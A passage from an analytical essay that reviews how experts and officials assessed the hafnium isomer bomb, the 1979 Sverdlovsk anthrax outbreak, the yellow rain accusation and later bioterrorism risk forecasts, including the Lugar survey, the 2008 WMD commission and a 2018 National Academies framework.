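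Collins replied that his newer experiments pointed to X-rays of lower energy than he had first reported, and that aluminium in the Argonne sample had blocked them. The Argonne team built a new sample without aluminium and designed a second test for low-energy X-rays. *Search for X-ray-induced Decay of the 31-year Isomer of 178Hf* (Ahmad, Banar and colleagues) again reported no significant difference at any X-ray energy for which anyone had claimed an effect. Collins objected that the new sample contained too little of the isomer.

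An experiment can set an upper limit on the size of an effect, but it cannot show that the effect is exactly zero. Argonne National Laboratory's *High-Precision and High-Sensitivity Experiments* put the limit for any triggering at 10,000 to 100,000 times below the published claims.

### The case for Collins

Collins was a serious physicist who had done pioneering work in the 1980s on a tantalum isomer that X-rays really can trigger, although only at far higher energies and with no obvious practical use. His objection to the first Argonne sample was specific enough for the team to design a new test around it. In 2002 his group also reported a new effect of four standard deviations at SPring-8, a Japanese synchrotron, using a weaker beam that they could tune to one X-ray energy at a time. They attributed the effect to the involvement of the atom's electrons, the possibility that the early critics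 had left open.

He could also have questioned the independence of the Argonne team, since one of its members, Dennis McNabb, had already published one of the three critical comments. But a lack of independence can't explain why James Carroll found nothing in several X-ray experiments he ran with new collaborators after leaving the Dallas group. Carroll was a co-author of the 1999 paper and had strong reason to hope for a positive result.

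The Japanese data did not persuade the sceptics either. A Russian theorist, Evgenii Tkalya, calculated that the proposed mechanism was many orders of magnitude too weak. Richard Garwin, a member of the JASON panel, asked how Collins had chosen the baseline for a later graph, and what the data looked like outside the graph's narrow range of energies.

Officials had a harder time weighing these arguments than specialists did. *The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, a Livermore report written after both Argonne tests, acknowledged that an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the effect was real or the Texas group had read its data too optimistically. But some nuclear physicists outside the dispute had made up their minds by 2004. That year, *Nuclear structure of 178Hf related to the spin-16, 31-year isomer*, by Sun, Zhou and colleagues, described the first reports of triggering as refuted.

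### The programme goes ahead

In 2002 a senior Pentagon official asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre funded by the Defense Department, for a separate review. The institute reported in September that the 1999 paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review". Weinberger reports that DARPA sponsored its own internal review, and that those reviewers also expressed grave doubts about the experiments.

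DARPA went ahead anyway, and at the end of 2002 it set up a panel to study how to produce the isomer in quantity, although nobody outside Collins's group had managed to trigger it. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist on the panel, begged the chairman, Ehsan Khan, to invite someone from the Argonne team to the first meeting, where Collins was due to speak. By Herrmannsfeldt's account, Khan refused because it would be "too disruptive". In August 2003 Herrmannsfeldt and four other panel members, supported by several prominent physicists, asked for an urgent independent review of the evidence. DARPA had not acted on the request by the following May.

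DARPA had planned to spend $30 million on the project over two years. In early 2004 it cut that roughly in half, and a spokesperson said the programme now consisted only of "rigorous and reproducible proof-of-concept experiments". In March the Washington Post's Sunday magazine ran Weinberger's cover story on the bomb, and Congress took an interest.

AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* reports that the House and Senate committees both recommended denying all of the $4 million that DARPA requested for 2005. The House committee cited distinguished scientists' failure to repeat the 1998 experiment, and was especially sceptical of researching production before anyone had shown that triggering was possible. It wanted to end the programme and leave any further research to the nuclear weapons laboratories. The Senate committee still saw "a large potential payoff",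 but only in a smaller programme of basic research. Zimmerman writes that within months the law barred the Defense Department from spending its money on isomers.

Zimmerman was a party to this dispute. He commissioned the JASON review, signed the letter of August 2003 and first told Weinberger about the project. His account and Weinberger's are therefore not fully independent, and both are hostile to the programme. The measurements at Argonne and the committees' published reasons do not depend on either account.

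### The argument from technological surprise

DARPA acknowledged the criticism but said the danger of "technological surprise" by a foreign adversary justified the work. In 2002 the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies supported this argument with a precedent, stating that less than six years passed between the first scientific paper on fission, in January 1939, and the first use of nuclear weapons, in August 1945. The interval was actually six years and seven months, but the example still shows that new physics can become a weapon quickly.

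The evidence that an adversary was ahead was poor. A Defense Intelligence Agency official told Zimmerman that Russia had shown "interest" in isomers and had a large, expensive site whose purpose was unknown. The official concluded that the site was probably for isomer research. General Keegan had drawn a similar conclusion from an unexplained Soviet site in the 1970s, and had been wrong. Zimmerman compared the briefing to a British intelligence paper written after the Second World War, which warned that other powers would keep experimenting with carrier pigeons if Britain stopped.

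The comparison with fission is also misleading. Laboratories in several countries confirmed fission within weeks of learning about it in 1939, so the effort to build a bomb began with an effect that physicists had already reproduced. Weinberger pointed out in 2008 that nobody outside the Dallas group had reproduced the hafnium result in nearly ten years. Fission is a single case, chosen because it succeeded. A fair comparison would include the disputed claims that led nowhere, most of which have been forgotten.

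Weinberger's more general reply is that not everything is equally possible. "An adversary might get there first" is true of any weapon that nobody has ruled out, so officials cannot use it to choose among them. She argues that they should estimate how likely a surprise is in each field and spend accordingly. They should prepare for known dangers and try to understand unknown ones, but not "bet the farm" on the unknown ones. She applies the same test to antimatter bombs. Nobody has a feasible way to make enough antimatter for one, let alone store it.

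A strange idea can still merit a cheap early test if there is a small chance it could lead to a very powerful weapon. Weinberger thought it reasonable to explore hafnium at first, even over some scientists' objections, because the Pentagon can't always wait for a consensus. Because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, a sound negative result at Argonne was also evidence that no Russian laboratory could trigger hafnium this way.

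### The replication DARPA did not fund

Weinberger's main criticism is that DARPA never paid an independent group to repeat the 1998 experiment and funded only experimenters who had taken part in the original work. She also faults it for concentrating on that one result and neglecting other isomers and approaches, which was a poor way to guard against surprise even for someone who believed in isomer weapons. The government did get independent tests from the Department of Energy, but DARPA, which ran the weapons programme, was free to disregard them.

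DARPA also worked on producing the isomer before it had settled whether the isomer could be triggered. This was the wrong order, because producing the isomer was worthless without a way to trigger it. Even with one, production would have been ruinously expensive, since Weinberger puts the cost at $1 billion a gram.

After Congress acted, supporters turned to the Department of Energy for money and arranged another test, called TRIP, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Its leader, Pat McDaniel, had co-written the 1999 paper. Zimmerman suggested runs with no sample and runs with ordinary hafnium, under computer control so that the experimenters could not adjust their instruments to favour the result they hoped for. The organisers rejected all his suggestions. Khan later wrote to former panel members that an evaluation board had recommended further research because the test was so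 successful. But Zimmerman wrote in 2007 that the results had never been published, so other physicists could not check them. John Gibbons, a former presidential science adviser, reviewed a book on the affair in *Imaginary Weapons* (2007). He blamed secrecy for part of the delay in discrediting the bomb, because classification can protect bad ideas from scrutiny.

Collins estimated that about one in 600 of the relevant X-ray interactions would trigger a nucleus. Herrmannsfeldt calculated that even on this assumption, each release of energy would require more than six times as much energy in X-rays as it returned, and that an explosive chain reaction was impossible. Hartouni (2008), in *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, reached a similar conclusion about power systems and attributed the problem to physical properties that all nuclear isomers share, not to engineering.

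The claim that hafnium could lead to a new class of weapon was therefore overblown, and later evidence has confirmed JASON's verdict. Physicists still study other ways of releasing the energy in isomers, including those of hafnium, but *Isomer depletion via nuclear excitation by inelastic electron scattering* (2026) is theoretical.

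## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and the Soviet weapons programme

Dozens of people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Unlike physicists who doubted the hafnium bomb, who could repeat the experiment, scientists outside the Soviet Union could not check the cause of the deaths themselves, because the Soviet government held the records and kept foreign investigators out. Several capable American scientists came to find the government's explanation plausible, but it turned out to be false.

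Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and people usually catch it from infected animals or their meat. In April and May 1979 it killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19. If the anthrax had escaped from there, the Soviet Union might have been breaking the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which it had signed in 1972. An accident alone would not have proved a violation, because the convention allows defensive research.

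### The American suspicion

The first reports came from Soviet émigrés. In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, and a few months later it reported an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. Declassified documents collected in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that in October 1979 the CIA at first treated a weapons accident as one possible explanation among several. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of biological agents.

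That month the US embassy asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied within days that anthrax had broken out naturally among livestock, and that people had fallen ill after eating meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. American officials rejected this account, but they too blamed meat for some of the cases. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, and the analysts believed that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within days. They therefore supposed, correctly, that the first victims had inhaled it and, wrongly, that later ones had eaten contaminated beef.

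The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence, and he was not persuaded. The intelligence reports, mostly second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, which made him doubt the sources. In hindsight they were probably right about this, because the victims had not caught the disease from food. Meselson also gave weight to an American professor who had been working in Sverdlovsk that spring and had noticed nothing unusual. This was a good reason to doubt the rumours of a thousand deaths, but it did not help establish the cause, because a visitor to a city of over a million people could miss a hundred cases of anthrax whether they came from meat or from the air.

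### How the Soviet account won support

In August 1986 Meselson questioned four Soviet physicians in Moscow who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. He told American officials afterwards that their story "seemed to hang together", though he did not yet think it satisfactory and wanted to check it. The State Department commented that he had failed to ask the tough questions. In April 1988 Soviet medical officials presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

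In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) described the account given by visiting Soviet officials. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. They traced the outbreak to a 29-ton lot of badly sterilised bone meal, which a local plant had sold as animal feed. Owners had then slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately. Almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at one ceramics factory, where infected meat had been on sale. Only one child had fallen ill, which the officials attributed to families saving scarce meat for the adult with the heaviest job and schools serving inspected meat. One of the visitors showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines.

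Meselson called the Soviet account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, and urged the next US administration to review its own version. He also asked for more autopsy data and for interviews with survivors. But he thought further Soviet documents could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

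The main dissenters were in the American government. In May 1988 a secret CIA report, subtitled "The Deception Continues", criticised the Soviet lectures, including the claim that more men had died because the head of the household got the largest helping of meat. The Defense Intelligence Agency had argued publicly in 1986 that Soviet biological work went far beyond any reasonable need for protection. But much of the government's evidence was classified, so outside scientists had to choose between a detailed account from doctors they had met and a conclusion they could not check.

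### Defectors and an admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Soviet institute, defected to Britain. He described a huge Soviet weapons programme hidden inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal papers that show how officials in Moscow responded. A memorandum of December 1989 records a decision to keep claiming that the outbreak was natural. When the Foreign Ministry proposed a little more openness a few weeks later, the defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet denials, and the ministry backed down. In May 1990 a member of the Politburo sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading history of the programme. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they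 arrived.

A second defector, Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American accusations of the 1980s understated the problem.

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had admitted this. His statements were strong evidence, since governments seldom confess to violations they have not committed. But Yeltsin was repeating what the KGB had told him, and other Russian officials disagreed. As late as 1998 a general in the defence ministry said his own computer analysis showed that the more likely cause was sabotage by someone who wanted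 to discredit the institute.

### The study of 1994

Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992, and members returned in August 1993. Two Russian pathologists who had carried out autopsies in 1979 had kept notes and tissue that the team could study. Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that this material showed the victims had inhaled anthrax. The team then had to find out where the victims had been when they inhaled it.

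The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, describe these as follows:

- a government list of 68 people who had died, drawn up to compensate their families,
- interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors,
- names and dates on graves in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims,
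- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and
- hospital lists and the case histories of five survivors.

The list of the dead came from KGB records, so the team checked it against graves, autopsies and hospital lists, and found that it was probably complete or nearly so. Their final data covered 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

The team knew both the home and the workplace of another group of 66 patients, including some survivors, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66, 57 fell in a narrow zone about 4 km long, from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the zone but worked elsewhere, and the team mapped them at their homes instead, which brought the total to 60. That choice favoured the team's conclusion, but even without those three, 86% of the patients were in the zone.

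The team dated the release using a few patients who neither lived nor worked in the area. Five of them had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19, and a diary showed that the classes began on 2 April. The first patient fell ill on 4 April. According to records from the city's airport, 2 April was the only day in that period when the wind blew along the line of the zone. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed such a wind. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay along the same line, up to 50 km away.

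Many of the facts in the Soviet account were true, or close to it. The table compares how the two explanations deal with them.

| Observation | If the cause was meat | If the cause was airborne |
|---|---|---|
| Many victims worked at one ceramics factory | Infected meat was on sale there | The factory was downwind |
| Animals died south of the city | They were the source | They were downwind too |
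| People fell ill over nearly six weeks | They ate the meat on different days | Some people fall ill weeks after inhaling anthrax |
| Almost no children fell ill | Working adults got the meat | Still unexplained |
| Most victims spent the day in one narrow strip | No obvious reason | The wind blew that way on 2 April |

Only the last row clearly separates the explanations, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could have filled it in before 1992. The meat explanation even fits the evidence about the children better. The documents the team obtained also changed the apparent order of events. Soviet officials had dated the first animal case to 29 March, before the human cases, but the earliest livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April.

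The study did not show what Compound 19 had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that very little anthrax had escaped, perhaps little enough to have come from permitted research. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 estimate was at least 10,000 times larger, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at the new figure. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, asked why the Soviet Union would have gone to such lengths to conceal a mere research accident. The case that the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention rests mainly on the defectors and Yeltsin's admission.

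### Why capable people were wrong

The scientists who found the Soviet account plausible in 1988 relied heavily on case numbers, autopsy photographs and field findings that Soviet officials had chosen to show them. They judged the account mainly by whether it was consistent and fitted what they knew about anthrax. But Soviet officials could have produced such an account even if it was false, because Soviet doctors knew what an outbreak from bad meat looks like. Suppose a scientist thought the two explanations equally likely before the lectures, and had a 90% chance of hearing such a good account if it was true and an 80% chance if it was a cover story. Hearing it should then have raised the scientist's confidence in the account only from 50% to 53%.

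The four doctors Meselson met in 1986 were not necessarily all lying. One of them, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated victims in 1979 and later co-authored the 1994 study. Hoffman's documents show that Soviet officials deceived one another as well as foreigners, so an honest doctor could have passed on a false account. Meselson's impression of the doctors therefore could not settle whether their account was true.

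An investigator who knew nothing about Compound 19 would have been right to suspect contaminated meat first. Anthrax had been present among animals in the region since before 1917, and one publication reported 35 outbreaks there between 1956 and 1968.

Many people in the West also doubted that the Soviet Union had much reason to cheat. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. Davis (1999) argues in *Nuclear blindness* that this gave the false impression that such weapons did not work, and that Western governments "went to sleep" after the 1972 convention banned them. They closed intelligence desks and lost people who understood the subject. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat nebulous. The doubters assumed that Soviet leaders shared the American view of the weapons, and the convention provided no inspections to test that assumption. As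 late as December 1994, after both defections, Wade still wrote that the superpowers had tried only half-heartedly to develop chemical and biological weapons.

It was therefore complacent to judge the Soviet account plausible, although Meselson was right to ask for more evidence, and his request led to the study that proved him wrong. Believing the story about meat meant misjudging one accident. The wider belief that the Soviet Union had no serious programme was a much larger error, because it left the governments that held it unprepared for an entire arsenal.

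### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies with fungal toxins for use against villagers and resistance fighters in Laos and Cambodia. Many of the witnesses were Hmong, a people from the Laotian highlands who had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. They described a yellow rain that fell from aircraft and made people ill. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, gives the alleged toll in Laos by the end of 1981 as 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths. The US government also had samples of yellow spots on leaves and stones, and a laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported toxins in some of the samples it tested.

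*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) recounts how scientists discredited this evidence. In January 1982 a British government scientist saw under a microscope that a sample was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples and found the same. American officials answered that the pollen was a deliberate ingredient of the weapon. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that it came from plant families common in South-East Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, which would be odd in a factory product. Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, heard a description of the spots and concluded that they were bee droppings.

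Western entomologists did not know whether the honeybees of tropical Asia defecated in large enough groups to look like rain. In 1977 Chinese scientists had traced a yellow rain in Jiangsu Province to mass flights of honeybees. Some villagers had taken it for poison from aircraft. Western investigators did not learn of the scientists' article until 1983. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague went to Thailand and watched a swarm drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more, flying so high that the bees were hard to see. A month later an American government team was caught in a similar shower.

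The other evidence was no stronger. A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no toxins, and British and Swedish laboratories found none in about 120 more. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with larger amounts of the same toxins for years, so contamination might explain its results. Early interviewers had asked leading questions, and their interpreters had picked out refugees who said they had seen attacks. When the government team reinterviewed witnesses, a man who had reported seeing six deaths "with his own eyes" said he had only heard about them. The refugees had fled a war, and their wounds and illnesses had other likely causes, including explosions, smoke and disease.

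The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, which still has defenders. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reviewed 8,529 declassified pages and concluded that the evidence strongly, though not definitively, supported the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used. They found that refugees' reports before 1983 agreed with other intelligence, such as data on battles and flight paths, more than 60% of the time. But the reports would also have matched this intelligence if refugees had mistaken bee droppings for poison during real air raids. Katz and Singer add that bees cannot explain the similar claims from Afghanistan. However, Robert Gates, then the nominee for CIA director, told the Senate in 1991 that the agency's claim about Afghanistan had been false.

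Researchers could still settle one disagreement by checking the records. Katz and Singer write that every control sample, taken from people who had not been attacked, was free of toxins. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 internal report listing 24 positive results among 146 controls. If that report is right, a positive test was not evidence of an attack. On the evidence now public, the accusation of toxin warfare was overblown, though Tucker leaves open whether someone used a different chemical.

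### The same doubts, with different evidence

Meselson approached Sverdlovsk and yellow rain in much the same way. He distrusted second-hand witnesses, looked for a natural explanation and wanted independent scientists to check the government's claims. This worked for yellow rain because he and others could get samples, laboratories in several countries could test them, and a field trip could have shown that bees do not produce such showers. He had at first suggested that the toxins occurred naturally in the area. Kucewicz's Wall Street Journal article *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone* (1985) attacked him for abandoning this idea after his own samples tested negative, but scientists should abandon a hypothesis that fails.

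At Sverdlovsk he had a natural explanation but no way to test it. American officials had pressed the case for yellow rain and withheld evidence against it, so it made sense to be most skeptical of their claims. But in the anthrax case the Soviet government had the most to hide, and its account deserved at least as much suspicion.

Wampler and Blanton think the collapse of the yellow rain charge probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the anthrax charge, since both came from the same agencies. An agency's past mistakes justify checking its next claim more carefully, but they do not show that the claim is false. The bee explanation for yellow rain also did not rule out Soviet biological weapons. Until outside scientists could visit Sverdlovsk, they had good reason to call the cause of the outbreak undecided, and to be more suspicious because Moscow would not let them in.

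## Bioterrorism forecasts and the National Academies' assessments

Terrorists have far fewer resources than the Soviet Union had for its secret biological weapons program, but they became the main American worry after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn. Two groups of experts soon gave numerical estimates of the risk, with deadlines that have now passed.

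### Senator Lugar's survey

Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, helped create the programme under which the United States paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union. In late 2004 and early 2005 he sent 21 questions to 132 specialists in security and the spread of weapons. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives the answers of the 85 who replied. Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. He had picked people whose opinions he respected, from the political right and left and from several countries, and had left out officials serving in the administration.

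The respondents estimated the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world. The biological question was about a major terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities".

| Type of attack | Within five years: average (median) | Within ten years: average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Major biological attack | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Major chemical attack | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
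| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

Most of the averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Four people thought a nuclear attack within ten years was certain. Many others seem to have answered exactly 50%, which people often choose when they have no idea. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that 12% of the answers were in the band from 50% to 59%, and only about 4% were in each of the neighbouring bands.

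Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of at least one such attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He did not explain how he calculated these figures, and Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them. He may have derived them from the medians, which would imply a 48% chance of at least one attack in five years and 67% in ten if the four kinds of attack were independent. But Lugar noted that the risks are not independent, and if the same conditions favour all four kinds of attack, the combined chance is lower.

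### How the survey turned out

Booker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that none of these attacks had happened. This is somewhat debatable for chemical attacks, because insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying toxic industrial gas in 2007, though the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths.

An event with a 20% chance of happening should fail to happen four times out of five, so five years without an attack would not show that a 20% estimate was wrong. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) nevertheless remarked in December 2009 that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. Booker and colleagues calculated that the chance of four five-year periods in a row without an attack is 81% if the true risk in each period is 5%, 52% if it is 15%, and 4% if it is 55%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the highest estimates, but it hardly helps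 to distinguish an estimate of 5% from one of 15%.

Booker and colleagues went further and argued that nearly all good forecasters would have given estimates below 10%, but the data do not support so strong a claim. In their own example, a statistical update for the lack of attacks lowers the average ten-year estimate for a nuclear attack only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

The four ten-year averages are harder to defend together. If they had been right, and the risks independent, the world would have had only a 20% chance of a decade without any of the attacks.

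The survey's questions about new nuclear powers are a better test of the experts' forecasts because the outcome doesn't depend on a single rare event. The median forecast was that six more countries would have nuclear weapons within twenty years. Only North Korea is known to have acquired them, with its first test in 2006. Of the 63 people who answered the question, three had expected fewer than two new nuclear powers. The experts who gave high figures for terrorism therefore also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, which is much easier to count.

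The estimates as a whole were too high, although it remains undecided whether the biological one was. Lugar asked his experts for single figures without reasons, so nobody can now tell why they tended to overestimate the risks. Booker and colleagues recommend asking experts for a range and their reasoning. They also found 119 documents that cited the survey up to mid-2023, most of which ignored Lugar's warning about how to read it.

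### The commission of 2008

In 2007, Congress set up the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, with five Democrats and four Republicans. The members had about six months and interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts. *World at Risk* (2008), their report, forecast that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commission thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. Its opinion was not entirely independent of Lugar's survey, since Graham Allison, a Harvard specialist in nuclear terrorism, had answered the survey and also sat on the commission.

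Graham and Talent (2008), who led the commission, told the Senate in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman* that officials and outside experts believed no terrorist group could yet carry out a biological attack with mass casualties. They feared that a group could gain this ability quickly by recruiting people from a state weapons programme. They said the United States should worry more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists becoming biologists. That summer, the FBI had blamed the anthrax letters on a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

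The forecast could call an attack more likely than not, even though no group could carry out a large one, because it set no minimum number of deaths and because Graham and Talent counted chemical and radiological weapons too. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, objected that the forecast depended on a government estimate, which a single letter killing "one or several people" could satisfy. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* also gives Graham's defence that the 2001 letters had cost the government and the economy billions of dollars.

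On so broad a definition the forecast was unremarkable. Suppose one counts only the letters of 2001 and the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That makes two attacks in the fourteen years from 1995 to 2008, and at the same rate the chance of at least one more in the next five years is

1 − e^(−5 × 2/14) ≈ 51%.

Starting the count in the year of an attack inflates the rate. Counting the twenty years from 1989 gives 39%, still not far from even odds.

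Many readers would have taken the commission's claim as a forecast of mass casualties. Read that way, it was much bolder and had little evidence to support it. In *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, D'Agostino and Martin (2009) described the claim as "arguably not substantiated" in the commission's text. Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, said it was time to "retire the fear card".

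No mass-casualty attack of this kind had occurred by the end of 2013. In April of that year, someone mailed poisoned letters to President Obama and a senator, but nobody was hurt. A literal reader could count those letters as fulfilling the forecast. Because the forecast included the word "unless", the commission could also have credited decisive action for five years without a major attack. But the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast in January 2010 with the same condition, so its members evidently did not think governments had yet done enough. Read as a warning of mass casualties, the forecast was overblown. Its wording was a larger fault than the miss, because it covered both a poisoned letter and a catastrophe.

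### The argument from tacit knowledge

The commission quoted former secretary of the navy Richard Danzig as saying that only "a thin wall of terrorist ignorance and inexperience" protected Americans. The Register (2008), a technology news site, picked out the line and complained that reasonable critics rarely got a hearing when such reports appeared. Those critics thought that terrorists' ignorance and inexperience offered much more protection than Danzig suggested.

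Their argument starts from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea in the 1950s. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None managed it from published papers alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

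In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel argued that American intelligence analysts assessing biological weapons focused too much on the spread of equipment and information and too little on the people who would have to use them. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several state programmes with terrorist efforts. She found that the Soviet programme, despite its money and staff, could need years to get established work going at a new site, even with full documentation. Much of the skill belonged to teams rather than to individuals, and secrecy kept the teams from learning from one another. Terrorist groups have fewer people and must be at least as secretive.

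If they are right, the commission had somewhat less reason for its main fear, because one recruited expert would bring only part of what the group needed. The FBI's conclusion about the anthrax letters fits either view, because it attributes the attack to a biologist who acted alone but had long experience and a professional laboratory.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The sceptics' strongest example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway. It had thousands of followers, including science graduates from good universities, and estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. In the early 1990s it tried to make and spread biological agents, but these attempts are not known to have killed anyone. Its chemical weapons were more effective, and the Potomac Institute puts the toll of the subway attack at 12 dead and 5,500 injured.

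Aum Shinrikyo had intent, money and privacy, so its failure to make an effective biological weapon is good evidence that these are not enough. But it was an unusual organisation with an erratic leader, and that may explain some of its troubles better than the difficulty of the biology does. Al-Qaeda made the other most serious terrorist attempt, which the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan cut short. Even if each attempt had a 50% chance of success, both would fail a quarter of the time. With so few attempts on record, nobody can say how difficult the task is for a capable group.

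Danzig later interviewed former members of the cult. He and his colleagues concluded that chemical weapons had been more accessible to the cult than biological ones, which supports the sceptics. They also compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are empty but some are loaded.

### Easier tools, and the one success

One reply to the sceptics, from people who took the threat more seriously, is that tools get easier to use. Companies make money by turning an expert's skill into a product that others can buy, so a task that once took years of practice may become routine. The sceptics answer that a new tool requires skills of its own, which buying it does not provide. Both sides can be right about different stages of a project, and the overall effect depends on whether the easier tools help with the stage that limits it. Experiments are needed to settle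 whether AI can substitute for tacit knowledge, and researchers were still disputing the results of one in 2026.

The other reply is that a single successful attack would be enough to justify concern. If an attempt has only a 1% chance of working but would kill 100,000 people if it did, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths per attempt, which would more than warrant precautions. But this calculation is not evidence that the chance is 1% rather than one in a million. DARPA used similar reasoning to defend its work on hafnium. Unlike hafnium weapons, biological weapons are known to work, as the old state programmes showed, so the dispute is about who could make them.

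### The framework of 2018

*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), written by a National Academies committee for the Department of Defense, sets out four factors for judging how much concern a capability deserves. The report avoids percentages and dates.

| Factor | What an analyst considers |
|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How mature the technique is and how easily people can use it |
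| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, the likely number of casualties, and how predictable the result is |
| Requirements of actors | The expertise, resources and organisation an attacker would need |
| Potential for mitigation | How well a country could prevent, detect and respond to an attack |

The sceptics' argument falls under one of the factors, the requirements of actors, and the problems of delivery fall under another, usability as a weapon. An analyst who looked only at the technology would miss both. The factors also help analysts avoid the opposite mistake of dismissing a technique because it is hard to use. Such a technique may still deserve concern if the country has no defence against its effects.

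The committee assessed each of twelve capabilities in words rather than numbers, then ranked them against each other. It placed some kinds of work on known viruses and bacteria in the top group, mainly because the technology was already usable. Using microbes to produce harmful chemicals in the body also ranked in the top group, because something so unfamiliar might defeat existing defences. Creating entirely new pathogens ranked low because they would be so difficult to design and build. Spreading a harmful trait through a human population by inheritance ranked last, because the attacker would have to wait generations for the trait to spread.

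A high rank means only that the committee thought a capability deserved more concern than others on the list. Nobody can convert a rank into a probability of attack, so the ranking can hardly be scored as a forecast, and the lack of an attack can't refute it. The committee also gave no formula for combining the four factors, so two careful analysts could reach different rankings from the same facts. The ranking is still more useful than Lugar's averages for deciding how to divide a budget.

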